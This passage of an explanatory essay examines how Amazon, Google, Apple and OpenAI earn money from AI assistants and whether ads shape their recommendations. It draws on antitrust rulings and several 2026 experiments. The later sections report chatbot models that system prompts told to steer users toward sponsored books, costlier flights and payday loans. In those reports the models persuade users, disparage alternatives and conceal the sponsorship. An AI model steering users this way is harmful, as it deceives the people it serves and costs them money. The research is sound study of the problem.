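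Autopilotbrand.com checked whether each recommended product had an ad on the search page, not whether the assistant's recommendation was itself an ad. Suppose a mattress company loses the auction for the search page but wins a sponsored placement in the assistant's answer. The study would count its mattress among the 85.7% without a sponsored listing, even though the company paid for the recommendation. The assistant can also give an organic recommendation for a mattress that has an ad on the search page. The true share of paid recommendations could therefore be higher or lower than 14.3%. Marketplace Pulse doesn't mention whether the assistant marked any of the 12,810 picks as sponsored.

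The 14.3% is also hard to interpret because Marketplace Pulse doesn't give the share of all products on the search page that had sponsored listings. About 59% of the assistant's picks appeared on that page, so roughly a quarter of those had a sponsored listing (14.3 divided by 59.1). If a quarter of all products on the page were also advertised, the assistant was no more likely to pick an advertised product than any other. If only a tenth were, it was much more likely to pick advertised products, perhaps because popular brands advertise more.

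The two queries are also hard to compare because someone who types "queen mattress" may want to see what is available, while someone who asks for the best one wants a judgment. Even an honest expert might skip most of the first ten results. So the gap between the lists isn't evidence that the advice is good or bad.

Autopilotbrand.com, the source of the study, also has an interest in the result because it helps brands get recommended by AI systems. Its chief executive, Christian Umbach, told Marketplace Pulse that brands "cannot simply buy or rank their way" into the answers. He said they needed richer product information, which is roughly what his company sells. He may be right, but a finding that ads worked best would have hurt his business. All the data came from a single American account, and the company collected them around the time Amazon was introducing the new assistant. Marketplace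 Pulse calls the study a snapshot and thinks Amazon may add more advertising later.

A better test would ask the same questions from many accounts over several months and record the sponsored labels in the assistant's own answers. This would show how much of each answer is labeled as sponsored and whether that share is growing. It would still miss any influence that Amazon doesn't label.

### Do people who use the assistant spend more?

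Amazon's figures make these placements look attractive to advertisers. The company said in October 2026 that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past twelve months and that interactions had grown by 570% in a year. Jassy told analysts on a call that American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

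Alexa for Shopping was less than six months old at the time, so the 400 million must include people who used Rufus before the merger. Some of the growth in interactions probably came from moving the assistant into the search bar, where many people who would never have clicked on the Rufus icon now get an answer when they type a question. Amazon doesn't say how many of the 400 million found the answers useful, or how many scrolled past them to the products.

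The 50% figure doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, because people are more likely to want help with an expensive purchase. Suppose everyone spends $20 on a routine order, such as detergent, and $100 on something they need to think about, such as a coffee machine. If a quarter of non-users' orders are the expensive kind, non-users spend an average of $40 per order. If half of users' orders are, users spend an average of $60, which is 50% more, even though the assistant hasn't changed what anyone bought.

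The figure also measures the size of each order, not the number of orders. The assistant can put several things in a cart at once, so it may lead people to place one $60 order instead of two $30 orders, without spending more in total.

Amazon made similar claims for Rufus. PPC Land cites a 60% higher rate of completed purchases among shoppers who used it, and nearly $12 billion a year in "incremental" sales. The first number has the same weakness, since people who ask detailed questions about a product are often close to buying it. The second is more relevant because it is supposed to include only sales that would not have happened without Rufus, but it depends on Amazon's estimate of what shoppers would have bought anyway. The old case for the Echo relied on the same sort of estimate.

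Amazon could measure the effect properly by hiding the assistant from a random group of customers for a few months and comparing their spending with that of other customers. It tests other changes to its shop this way and may well have done so here, but Jassy compared people who chose to use the assistant with people who didn't.

Amazon also has a reason to want more ads in these conversations. Its advertising revenue grew by 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had forecast, and Jassy said he expected growth to return to the high teens over the holidays. He also expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main shopping agent people use in Amazon's store. The company had recently blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from the store.

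### Shopping by text message

On November 6, 2026, Amazon began letting a small group of American customers use Alexa for Shopping by text message. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that invited customers link their phone number and then text a contact called "Alexa Shopping". In one of Amazon's examples, a customer writes that they are out of dog food, are low on paper towels and need a birthday present for their sister. The assistant sends suggestions as it finds them, and can also fill the cart and place the order. Amazon said millions more customers would get the service within weeks.

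The announcement did not mention whether the replies would include ads. As Rijo points out, a text message has room for only a few products, so the ones Amazon includes will get almost all of the customer's attention. Text is easier to label than speech because the word "sponsored" stays on the screen next to the product, where the customer can reread it before ordering.

Customers without an invitation can join a waiting list for the assistant, but doing so signs them up "to get news and offers from Amazon by text". Amazon did not make clear in its announcement whether they could join the list without agreeing to the offers.

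## How did Google and Apple earn money from their assistants, and did it shape the answers?

Google and Apple depended less than Amazon on selling things through their assistants. In early 2017, analysts repeatedly asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how the company would make money from voice products like its Google Home speaker. He had no clear answer and said it was still "early days", according to Business Insider's *Google says the voice ads on Google Home aren't really ads*.

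### A film in the daily briefing

In March 2017, Bryson Meunier asked his Google Home speaker what his day was like. Google Assistant gave him the usual update, then added, "By the way, Disney's live-action 'Beauty and the Beast' opens today", and described the plot. Meunier posted a recording on Twitter. Other owners had noticed the message too.

Google denied that the *Beauty and the Beast* message on Google Home was advertising. Slate's *Google Home Is Playing Ads, But Google Says They Aren't Really Ads* (2017) quoted a spokesperson as saying "This isn't an ad" and that Assistant "invites our partners to be our guest and share their tales". Business Insider asked Google what this meant and got no reply. In a second statement, printed by Marketing Dive, Google said the message was part of My Day, a feature that sometimes followed useful information with "timely content", and that the company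 "could have done better in this case". Google soon dropped the message. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Home Beauty & The Beast Was A Developer Integration* (2017) reported Google's explanation that the message was a partner integration and that nobody had paid for it.

The two statements leave it unclear who chose the message. The first suggests that Disney was telling its own story, and the second that Google had picked out some news. If Disney paid nothing, this was not a sponsored placement, but Meunier could not have known that when he heard the film promoted.

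The promotion also came after the full answer to his question, so he lost a few seconds but didn't get worse information about his day. The promotion would have been more serious if he had asked which film to see.

### Shops that paid for sales

Google's shopping program linked revenue more closely to Assistant's answers. Partnerships with Walmart and Target already let people buy from them through Assistant and Google Express, Google's online shopping service. In March 2018, Google extended this to other retailers as Shopping Actions, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Shopping Actions*. Costco, Home Depot and Ulta Beauty were among the first to join. Retailers in the program could list their products in Google Search, on Google Express and in Assistant, with one cart for all three.

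Reports differed on what the retailers paid for. Meyer (2018), in *Google's Latest Search Program Could Help Retailers Fend Off Amazon*, wrote that they would pay each time Google referred a shopper. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping Actions For Voice Shopping & Assistant*, they paid only when someone bought something, and the program was an advertising feature, separate from organic search.

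Retailers would care whether they paid Google per referral or by commission. Suppose 100 people ask about a $40 toaster and five of them buy it. The shop would owe Google $50 at 50 cents a referral, or $20 at a 10% commission. If nobody bought the toaster, the shop would owe no commission but would still owe the referral fees.

A commission is also partly good for shoppers, because Google gains nothing by offering a toaster nobody wants. But at the same percentage, Google earns twice as much from an $80 toaster as from a $40 one, so its interests don't fully match the shopper's.

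Google said the program would not change its organic rankings. That promise meant less on a speaker, where a customer might hear only one offer.

Shopping Actions also limited customers to the retailers that had joined it. A few months after the launch, more than 70 retailers were live on the program and thousands had asked to join, according to Google's *New innovations remove friction from discovering products in store and online*. A customer using it to buy running shoes couldn't order from a shop still waiting to join, even if that shop sold the same pair for less. The program could therefore exclude a cheaper offer without Google ranking it lower.

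Amazon's customers faced a similar limit. Total Retail's *Google Launches Shopping Actions to Help Retailers Compete With Amazon* noted that they couldn't shop at Walmart from an Echo. The speaker people bought therefore affected which shops they could easily order from.

Google gave retailers a reason to join by saying that the average value of its partners' orders had grown by 30% after they joined. A shared cart may well encourage people to add another item. But the figure only compares orders before and after joining, so it includes any growth the retailers would have had anyway.

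### From Assistant to Gemini

Google has since been replacing Assistant with its chatbot, Gemini. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion monthly users by August 2026, and that 63% of them, about 630 million people, spoke to it. Gemini is therefore a voice assistant as well as a chatbot.

Partnerships with outside apps can also shape an assistant's answers. In September 2026 Google announced 14 more apps for Gemini, bringing the number of named partners to 27 in 42 days (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe*). They include the ticket seller SeatGeek and the rental listings site apartments.com. If Gemini can look up seats on SeatGeek but not with a competitor, someone looking for tickets will probably hear SeatGeek's prices, whether or not SeatGeek pays Google anything.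 Rijo notes that Google did not say which countries, account types or subscription levels could use the new apps.

Google is also preparing to put ads in the Gemini app. It has already tested them in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in a conversation. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, was hiring an engineering director to develop ads for Gemini. The listing describes using context from several messages in a chat to match people with relevant ads. Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work.

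According to Adegbola's *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (2026), the purpose is to identify commercial intent, advertisers' term for signs that a person may want to buy something. Most ordinary searches contain no such signs, so Google doesn't try to show ads on them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

Google can learn much more about what someone might buy from a conversation than from a single search. Suppose someone asks Gemini how to sleep in hot weather, then how much electricity a fan uses, and later mentions that they rent their apartment. They haven't asked to buy anything, but Google could infer from the messages together that they are a likely customer for a portable air conditioner. Google could therefore have a reason to advertise in a conversation even if none of the messages would have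 brought up ads in a search engine.

The job listing shows that Google wants these ads, but not when they will appear or how closely Google will tie them to Gemini's answers. An ad below the answer wouldn't change the advice. But if the air conditioner appeared among Gemini's own suggestions for sleeping better, it might replace a cheaper idea, such as closing the blinds during the day.

### Apple's share of Google's ads

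Apple sells phones, and Siri is one of the features that attract buyers. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive in charge of services, testified in the government's monopoly case against Google that Apple did not show ads in Siri. His testimony appears in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024). HackerNoon reprints part of that document in *Amazon, Apple, AT&T, and More Get Referenced in the U.S. v Google*.

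According to the same filing, at the time of the 2023 trial Siri first tried to do what the user asked or to answer the question itself. If Apple didn't have the answer, Siri could fall back on a web search. Users could also ask for a web search directly, for example by saying "show me pictures of puppies".

Apple earns money from web search. Since 2005, Google has paid Apple a share of its search advertising revenue to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's browser. The US Department of Justice (2024) put that share at 36% of net ad revenue in its closing argument slides. If an iPhone owner searches for running shoes in Safari and clicks an ad that earns Google a net $1, Apple gets 36 cents.

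Google paid Apple more than $20 billion under the agreement in 2022, about a sixth of Apple's operating income that year. If the whole payment was a 36% share of ad revenue, Google earned about $56 billion from ads on searches by Apple's customers. Siri probably accounted for little of this, because people mostly use it to get things done or ask for quick facts.

The arrangement does give Apple a reason to have Siri pass some questions to Google. Apple may earn a share of the ad money when that happens, but it gets nothing if Siri itself names a good pair of running shoes, because nobody clicks on a Google ad. But Cue testified that Apple wanted Siri to answer as much as possible itself, and most requests, such as setting a timer, would never have brought in ad money. There is no good evidence that Apple held back Siri's answers to earn more from search.

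### How a payment can matter without changing an answer

A company can influence what people hear by paying to be the default, even if it doesn't change its answers. Suppose 100 iPhone owners search for hiking boots, and 95 of them use whichever search engine came with the phone. Google would give them the same list whether or not it paid Apple. But if Apple had chosen Microsoft's Bing, those 95 would have got Bing's list, which might start with different boots.

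This kind of influence is hard to detect by checking answers. A researcher could find that the iPhone's results perfectly matched those on Google's own website, even though the payment determined which company's results nearly everyone saw.

In the US antitrust case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta found that people rarely change the default search engine, and that many don't know there is one or that they can change it. About half of all searches in the United States went through browsers, apps and search boxes covered by Google's exclusive deals. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion for such deals with Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and others.

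Over time, the payments can also change the answers. Search companies use people's clicks to learn which results are helpful. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. A search engine that isn't set as the default gets less data, which makes it harder to improve. Phone makers then have a good reason to choose Google again, because its results are better.

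Mehta found that the payments "unquestionably" helped to keep Apple from competing in search. Without them, Apple might have built its own search engine, and Siri could have used that engine for questions it couldn't answer itself. We can't tell whether the engine's answers would have been better than Google's.

### *United States v. Google*

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google argues in its appeal that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" its search engine because it gave users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most ad revenue (MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*).

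Both of these reasons may be true, and plenty of iPhone owners would pick Google if Apple asked them. But Google paid Apple on the condition that it remain the default. In 2009 and 2012 Apple sought the option to make other search engines the default while still receiving a share of Google's revenue, and Google refused. Google would have had less reason to insist if it had been confident that users would choose it anyway.

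In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine or Gemini but did not force it to sell its Chrome browser, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025) reported in *Judge rules Google must share some search data*. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) set out the details in December, and several concern assistants on devices sold in the United States.

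Google can no longer require phone makers to install Assistant or Gemini to get the Google Play app store. Android phone makers can hardly do without Google Play, and they can now get it while installing another company's assistant instead. Google also can't withhold payments or apps from a phone maker for installing a competing AI product.

Under the judgment, which names Siri, Google may still pay Apple to make its search engine or Gemini the default in Siri. But it can't make that payment depend on Apple also choosing Google in Safari or on another device. Apple could therefore keep Google in Safari, use a competitor in Siri and still get paid for Safari. Apple must also be free to promote other search engines and AI products.

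Google's default deals can now last no more than a year. Its previous agreement with Apple ran until 2026, with options to renew until 2031. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) predicted that yearly negotiations would give competitors, especially AI companies, a chance to become the default.

Google must also help some competitors give better answers. Companies that qualify, including AI companies that plan to compete in search, can get part of Google's search index and some of its user data. They can also use Google's search results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year, and for a shrinking share over the next four years. A new assistant could answer some questions with Google's results while its maker built its own search index.

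The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but in May Google still hadn't had to hand over any data because a technical committee had not worked out the license terms or privacy safeguards (MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026)).

### Should Google be allowed to keep paying?

The government had asked Mehta to ban Google's payments for search defaults. He agreed that a ban might increase competition, because Apple and others would have to look elsewhere for the money. But he worried about the companies that depend on the payments. Mozilla, for example, got about 80% of its revenue from its deal with Google. Mehta couldn't be certain that a ban would cause serious harm, but he thought the risk was reason enough to reject it. He also noted that AI companies had more money to compete with Google than earlier search engines did, and he was prepared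 to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

A one-year contract helps only if another company can afford to bid for the next one. Suppose Google earns $100 a year from one iPhone owner's searches and pays Apple $36 of it. A smaller company that shows fewer and less profitable ads might earn $30 from the same searches, so it couldn't match Google's offer even if it gave Apple all of it.

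Mehta acknowledged this problem, which is the main reason to doubt that his remedies will change much. However, an AI company with wealthy investors could afford to lose money on such a deal for several years to win customers. That would give Google a real competitor, but users would still get the assistant of whichever company paid the most.

The Justice Department and a group of states gave notice in February 2026 that they would appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026)). The department argues that Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without a ban before considering the harm to Google's partners. The states warn that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

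The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a research and advocacy group, also asked the appeals court to prohibit the payments. It pointed out that Mehta's second ruling left them in place even though he had condemned them in his first. Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

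### A Siri built on Gemini

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that a new version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple is Google's customer in this deal, whereas in the search deal Google pays for access to Apple's customers.

A language model could affect Siri's advice more than a default search engine does. The old Siri might send a question about headphones to a search engine and leave the user to read the results. A Siri built on a language model can compare the headphones and recommend a pair, so the company that trained the model has some influence over the choice. But Google would have no obvious financial reason to favor one pair unless it also earned money from ads or sales connected to the answer.

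The court's restrictions cover what Google pays Apple to make Gemini a default. They don't obviously apply when Apple buys a model from Google and presents the result as Siri.

### Three ways to pay for an assistant

The three companies' models differ most in how close the money comes to a particular recommendation.

| Assistant | Who pays | What they pay for | Where the payment could affect advice |
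|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Shoppers, merchants and advertisers pay Amazon | Goods, selling services and sponsored placements | Which product Alexa offers |
| Google Assistant, under Shopping Actions | Retailers paid Google | Completed sales | Which shops' products a customer could buy |
| Gemini, as planned | Advertisers would pay Google | Ads matched to a conversation | Which products appear with an answer, or possibly in it |
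| Siri | Google pays Apple | Being the default search engine | Which company answers when Apple sends a question to web search |

Amazon has the most direct reason to care which batteries a customer buys, because it may own the brand, sell the pack or charge another company to promote it. Under Shopping Actions, Google earned money only if the customer bought from a participating retailer, though it owned neither the batteries nor the shop. Apple gets a share of the ad revenue from all the searches it sends to Google, so it has little reason to care whether a customer buys Duracell or Energizer.

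Siri's users still didn't necessarily get the best advice. Apple's arrangement with Google influenced each answer less than Amazon's voice shopping did, but it affected far more searches and people. Users who got Google's results by default had no single bad recommendation to complain about.

There is also much less evidence about Google and Apple than about Amazon. Dash and colleagues tested 1,000 of Alexa's picks, but there is no comparable public audit of the products Google Assistant offered or of Siri's recommendations. So we don't know whether Google Assistant favored retailers that paid higher commissions, or how often a shop outside the program had a better price. The court in *United States v. Google* examined contracts, payments and market shares, but we can't learn either of those things from that evidence.

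Researchers have little time left to test the old Google Assistant, because Google is replacing it with Gemini. Gemini is a better subject, and they could start testing it before the ads arrive. If they recorded its answers to a few thousand shopping questions now, they could ask the same questions later and see which recommendations had changed. Google updates Gemini often, so they would also need a group of users who didn't get the ads, to separate the effect of advertising from the effect of model updates.

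## Can a chatbot steer shoppers to sponsored products, and do labels stop it?

The older Alexa had few ways to favor a product. It could name the product first and add a stock phrase such as "Amazon's Choice". A chatbot built on a large language model can also argue for the product. If a shopper looking for a tent mentions a baby, the chatbot can explain why the tent it favors is good for families. If the shopper thinks that tent costs too much, the chatbot can answer the objection and describe the cheaper tents in less appealing terms.

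A good salesperson does all of this too, often to the customer's benefit. It becomes *steering* when the chatbot moves the customer toward an option because that benefits someone else, such as an advertiser. The customer may not be able to tell, because steering can be worded the same way as honest advice.

### Which chatbots carry ads?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults on the free version and the low-cost Go plan, while more expensive plans had no ads. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate. According to Qiu and Mei's *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026),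 Microsoft also puts ads below the answer in its Copilot chatbot and introduces them with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation. Google sells ads in its AI search results and is preparing to bring them to Gemini. Amazon, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, mixes paid products into Alexa's suggestions.

An ad below the answer can still be closely tied to the advice. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a language model to work out from several messages what the user wants and to help select an ad. Advertisers then compete in an auction that gives more weight to ads that fit the conversation.

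OpenAI marks its ads with a gray background and the word "Sponsored". The blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* called the ads "barely-distinguished" and pointed out that Google's search ads also started with a colored background, which faded to white over the years.

### An experiment with 2,012 readers

The best evidence on whether chatbots can steer shoppers comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one to receive after the study, from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The titles came from popular "best books" lists and were priced between $2.99 and $10.

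The researchers' software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored, although nobody had paid for them. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were on average as suitable as the others, so readers who weren't steered would choose one about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page. The other four talked to a chatbot that showed its recommendations in a swipeable row. The chatbot ran on one of five models, two from China (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three from the United States (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5).

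| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
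| Persuasive chatbot told to hide what it was doing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect. The difference between 22.4% and 26.8% is small enough to be chance, so moving from a search page to a chatbot didn't make the top position much more valuable.

This differs from the Zurich battery experiment, in which 60% of students bought the first brand they heard. Those students heard about one pack at a time, and every pack had the same description. The readers could look at several books at once, and they probably cared more about what a book was about than the students cared about the brand of a free battery. A top position is likely to matter most when people can't easily compare the options or don't mind which one they get.

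Persuasion had a much larger effect. About 34 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book when the chatbot argued for it than when the chatbot only showed it first. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The models steered shoppers toward sponsored books because the researchers told them to. When the researchers asked only for placement, the chatbot described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same language. The 61.2% figure therefore shows what a company could achieve by telling its chatbot to steer shoppers, but isn't evidence that any company has done so.

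### How the chatbots persuaded people

The persuasive chatbots wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one. They praised sponsored books with superlatives and linked them to the tastes the reader had described. Outright false claims were rare, though slightly more common for sponsored books.

They also made the other books sound less appealing, by adding warnings or giving them only a flat description. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this happened more. The amount of praise was not linked to their choices in this way, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained so much of it.

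The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so this doesn't prove that the warnings changed people's minds. A hesitant reader might have prompted more warnings and also been easier to persuade. But if the warnings did matter, a shopper may not detect the steering by checking the sponsored product's description for exaggeration, because everything in it may be true while an equally good book gets one lukewarm sentence.

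### What did the labels do?

Sponsored products made up 61.2% of choices without the labels and warning and 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error ranges from about 12 points fewer sponsored choices to 1 point more. The labels may have helped a little, but they came nowhere near undoing the persuasion. The researchers also tested the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, with different people, which is another reason to be cautious about such a small difference.

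The chatbot promoted sponsored books just as strongly with the labels on screen as without them. It occasionally presented a book's sponsorship as a sign that the book was good or relevant.

Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. Without labels, only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did correctly identified the favored books 80% of the time.

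The labeled group's score of 35.1% looks surprisingly low, since the answer was on the screen. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot talked. Some may also have thought that a promotion didn't count as "bias" if they had been warned about it. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how many people saw the labels.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), though still far more than with neutral descriptions. The chatbot also became harder to catch, with the detection score falling to 9.5%. A company worried about its reputation might accept being less persuasive to lower the risk of being caught.

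An older experiment also found that people overlook ads in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot that either had no ads or wove them into its answers, with or without a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. People rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy when it disclosed its ads, which gives companies a reason to make their labels hard to notice. The models and disclosure design date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots.

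Labels seem more useful when the ad is separate from the advice. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, took 258 chatbot conversations and put the same short ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. When the ad had a "Sponsored" label, people's preferences shifted toward the end of the answer, where OpenAI and Microsoft put their ads. People also tended to dislike the positions where the ad was easiest to notice, so users and advertisers may prefer different positions.

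In that study, the answer stayed the same and the label marked exactly where the advertising began and ended. Salvi and colleagues' labels couldn't mark those boundaries, because the chatbot's descriptions of the unsponsored books were also part of the sales pitch.

### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced the people it persuaded, since they could easily have taken the money.

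The dollar offer is a fairly weak test of whether the persuasion harmed anyone. The books cost $7.40 on average, so if nearly two-thirds of people would rather have a dollar, most people didn't want their book much to begin with. The offer also can't show whether a persuaded reader would have enjoyed a different book more.

The sponsored books were also chosen at random from well-liked titles that matched the reader's request, so someone the chatbot persuaded to pick one probably still got a decent book. Real advertisers don't pay at random. A company may bid more because its product is excellent, or because the product is overpriced and leaves plenty of money for ads.

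The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them choose between the book and the dollar again. The share who kept their book hardly changed in the search group, but it fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, a drop of roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs. The fall was just as large in the group with labels, whose members already knew which books were sponsored. They may have minded the way the chatbot had argued more than the sponsorship itself.

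People may also be harder to persuade when they are spending their own money on a laptop. But a real advertiser could target shoppers who already lean toward its product, and they would be easier to persuade.

### An expensive flight to Mumbai

Salvi and colleagues told their models outright to persuade people. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler instruction on 23 models, each acting as the assistant on a flight booking site. The instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and that users don't normally see. It suggested that the model prioritize a few sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model.

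The assistant then had to recommend one of two flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $700, and the sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%.

Some instructions like this are reasonable for a model to follow. A hotel's chatbot should recommend the hotel's own restaurant, and a model that refused would be useless to the hotel. But the traveler here asked for a recommendation, and the model often suggested an option that cost hundreds of dollars more and offered nothing extra.

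Models recommended the expensive flight more often to people who seemed well off (64%) than to people who seemed poor (49%). To study this further, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

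Here α is the model's general leaning toward the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the user's extra cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. With fares of $600 and $1,350, the extra cost is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. Most models had a strong general leaning toward the sponsored flight. They also responded to the user's extra cost and, less consistently, to the commission.

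Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the type of user and whether the model reasoned first. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never made the sponsored flight sound better than the one the user wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

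The worst results came from a test with someone in financial trouble. The system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended one, but the other nine models tested did so more than 60% of the time.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests in May 2026 with ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, so the problem isn't limited to the models Wu and colleagues chose.

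The team also confirmed that the size of the commission hardly mattered, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising it from 1% to 20% would increase the site's earnings on a $1,350 ticket from $13.50 to $270, but it shifted the model's recommendations by no more than seven percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 shifted them by almost 80 points. The model seems to have followed the hint in its instructions without calculating how much the company would earn.

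The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, telling the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI.

The table probably contributed little to the drop, despite the paper's title. Another request, to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, didn't mention a table and still brought the rate for the ten models down to 2.4%. So the experiment mostly shows that a model will recommend the cheap flight if the user asks for it. That helps less with choosing a mattress, because the cheapest acceptable one may not be the best.

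A traveler who doesn't want to set a rule could tell the assistant to ignore any instruction to favor sponsors, which lowered the rate to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was less effective, with a rate of 20.1%. Users have to suspect a problem before they would make any of these requests.

The exact percentages in both papers also depend on how the researchers counted, because they used another language model to judge what each reply recommended. When Maier and colleagues ran the same 1,000 replies through three different judge models, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%. The results for disclosure varied even more. One model classified 5% of the replies as concealing the sponsorship, while the other two classified about a third that way. The drop after the users' requests was large with all three models.

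The payday loan results also held up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. They read 30 replies and estimated an error rate below 2%, but even if they found no errors, 30 replies are too few to rule out a rate close to 10%. The rate of harmful recommendations would still be very high. The researchers tested their protective requests only on flights, and someone who urgently needs money is unlikely to think of adding one.

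### Steering with a question

An assistant could also steer a shopper through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in September 2026.

In one example, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with similar prices and the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but its competitor is much better on another feature. Suppose the shopper puts 68% of the weight on that other feature, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The shopper truthfully answers comfort, so the assistant recommends the sponsored pair. Neither has lied, but on Li's scale the sponsored pair is worth 0.525 to this shopper and the competitor is worth 0.760.

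Li separated asking questions from recommending a product, so that the model making the recommendation didn't know which product was sponsored. With neutral questions, it picked the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). Nothing changed when Li told the model asking the questions that the platform would benefit from a particular product but to stay helpful. When Li told that model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the competitor's, the share rose to 70%. This made the result worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

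The mild instruction had no effect, which is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. All 40 cases were small, with invented preferences and two products that each had a single strength. The experiment shows that the method works when someone sets it up deliberately, but not how it would affect real shoppers.

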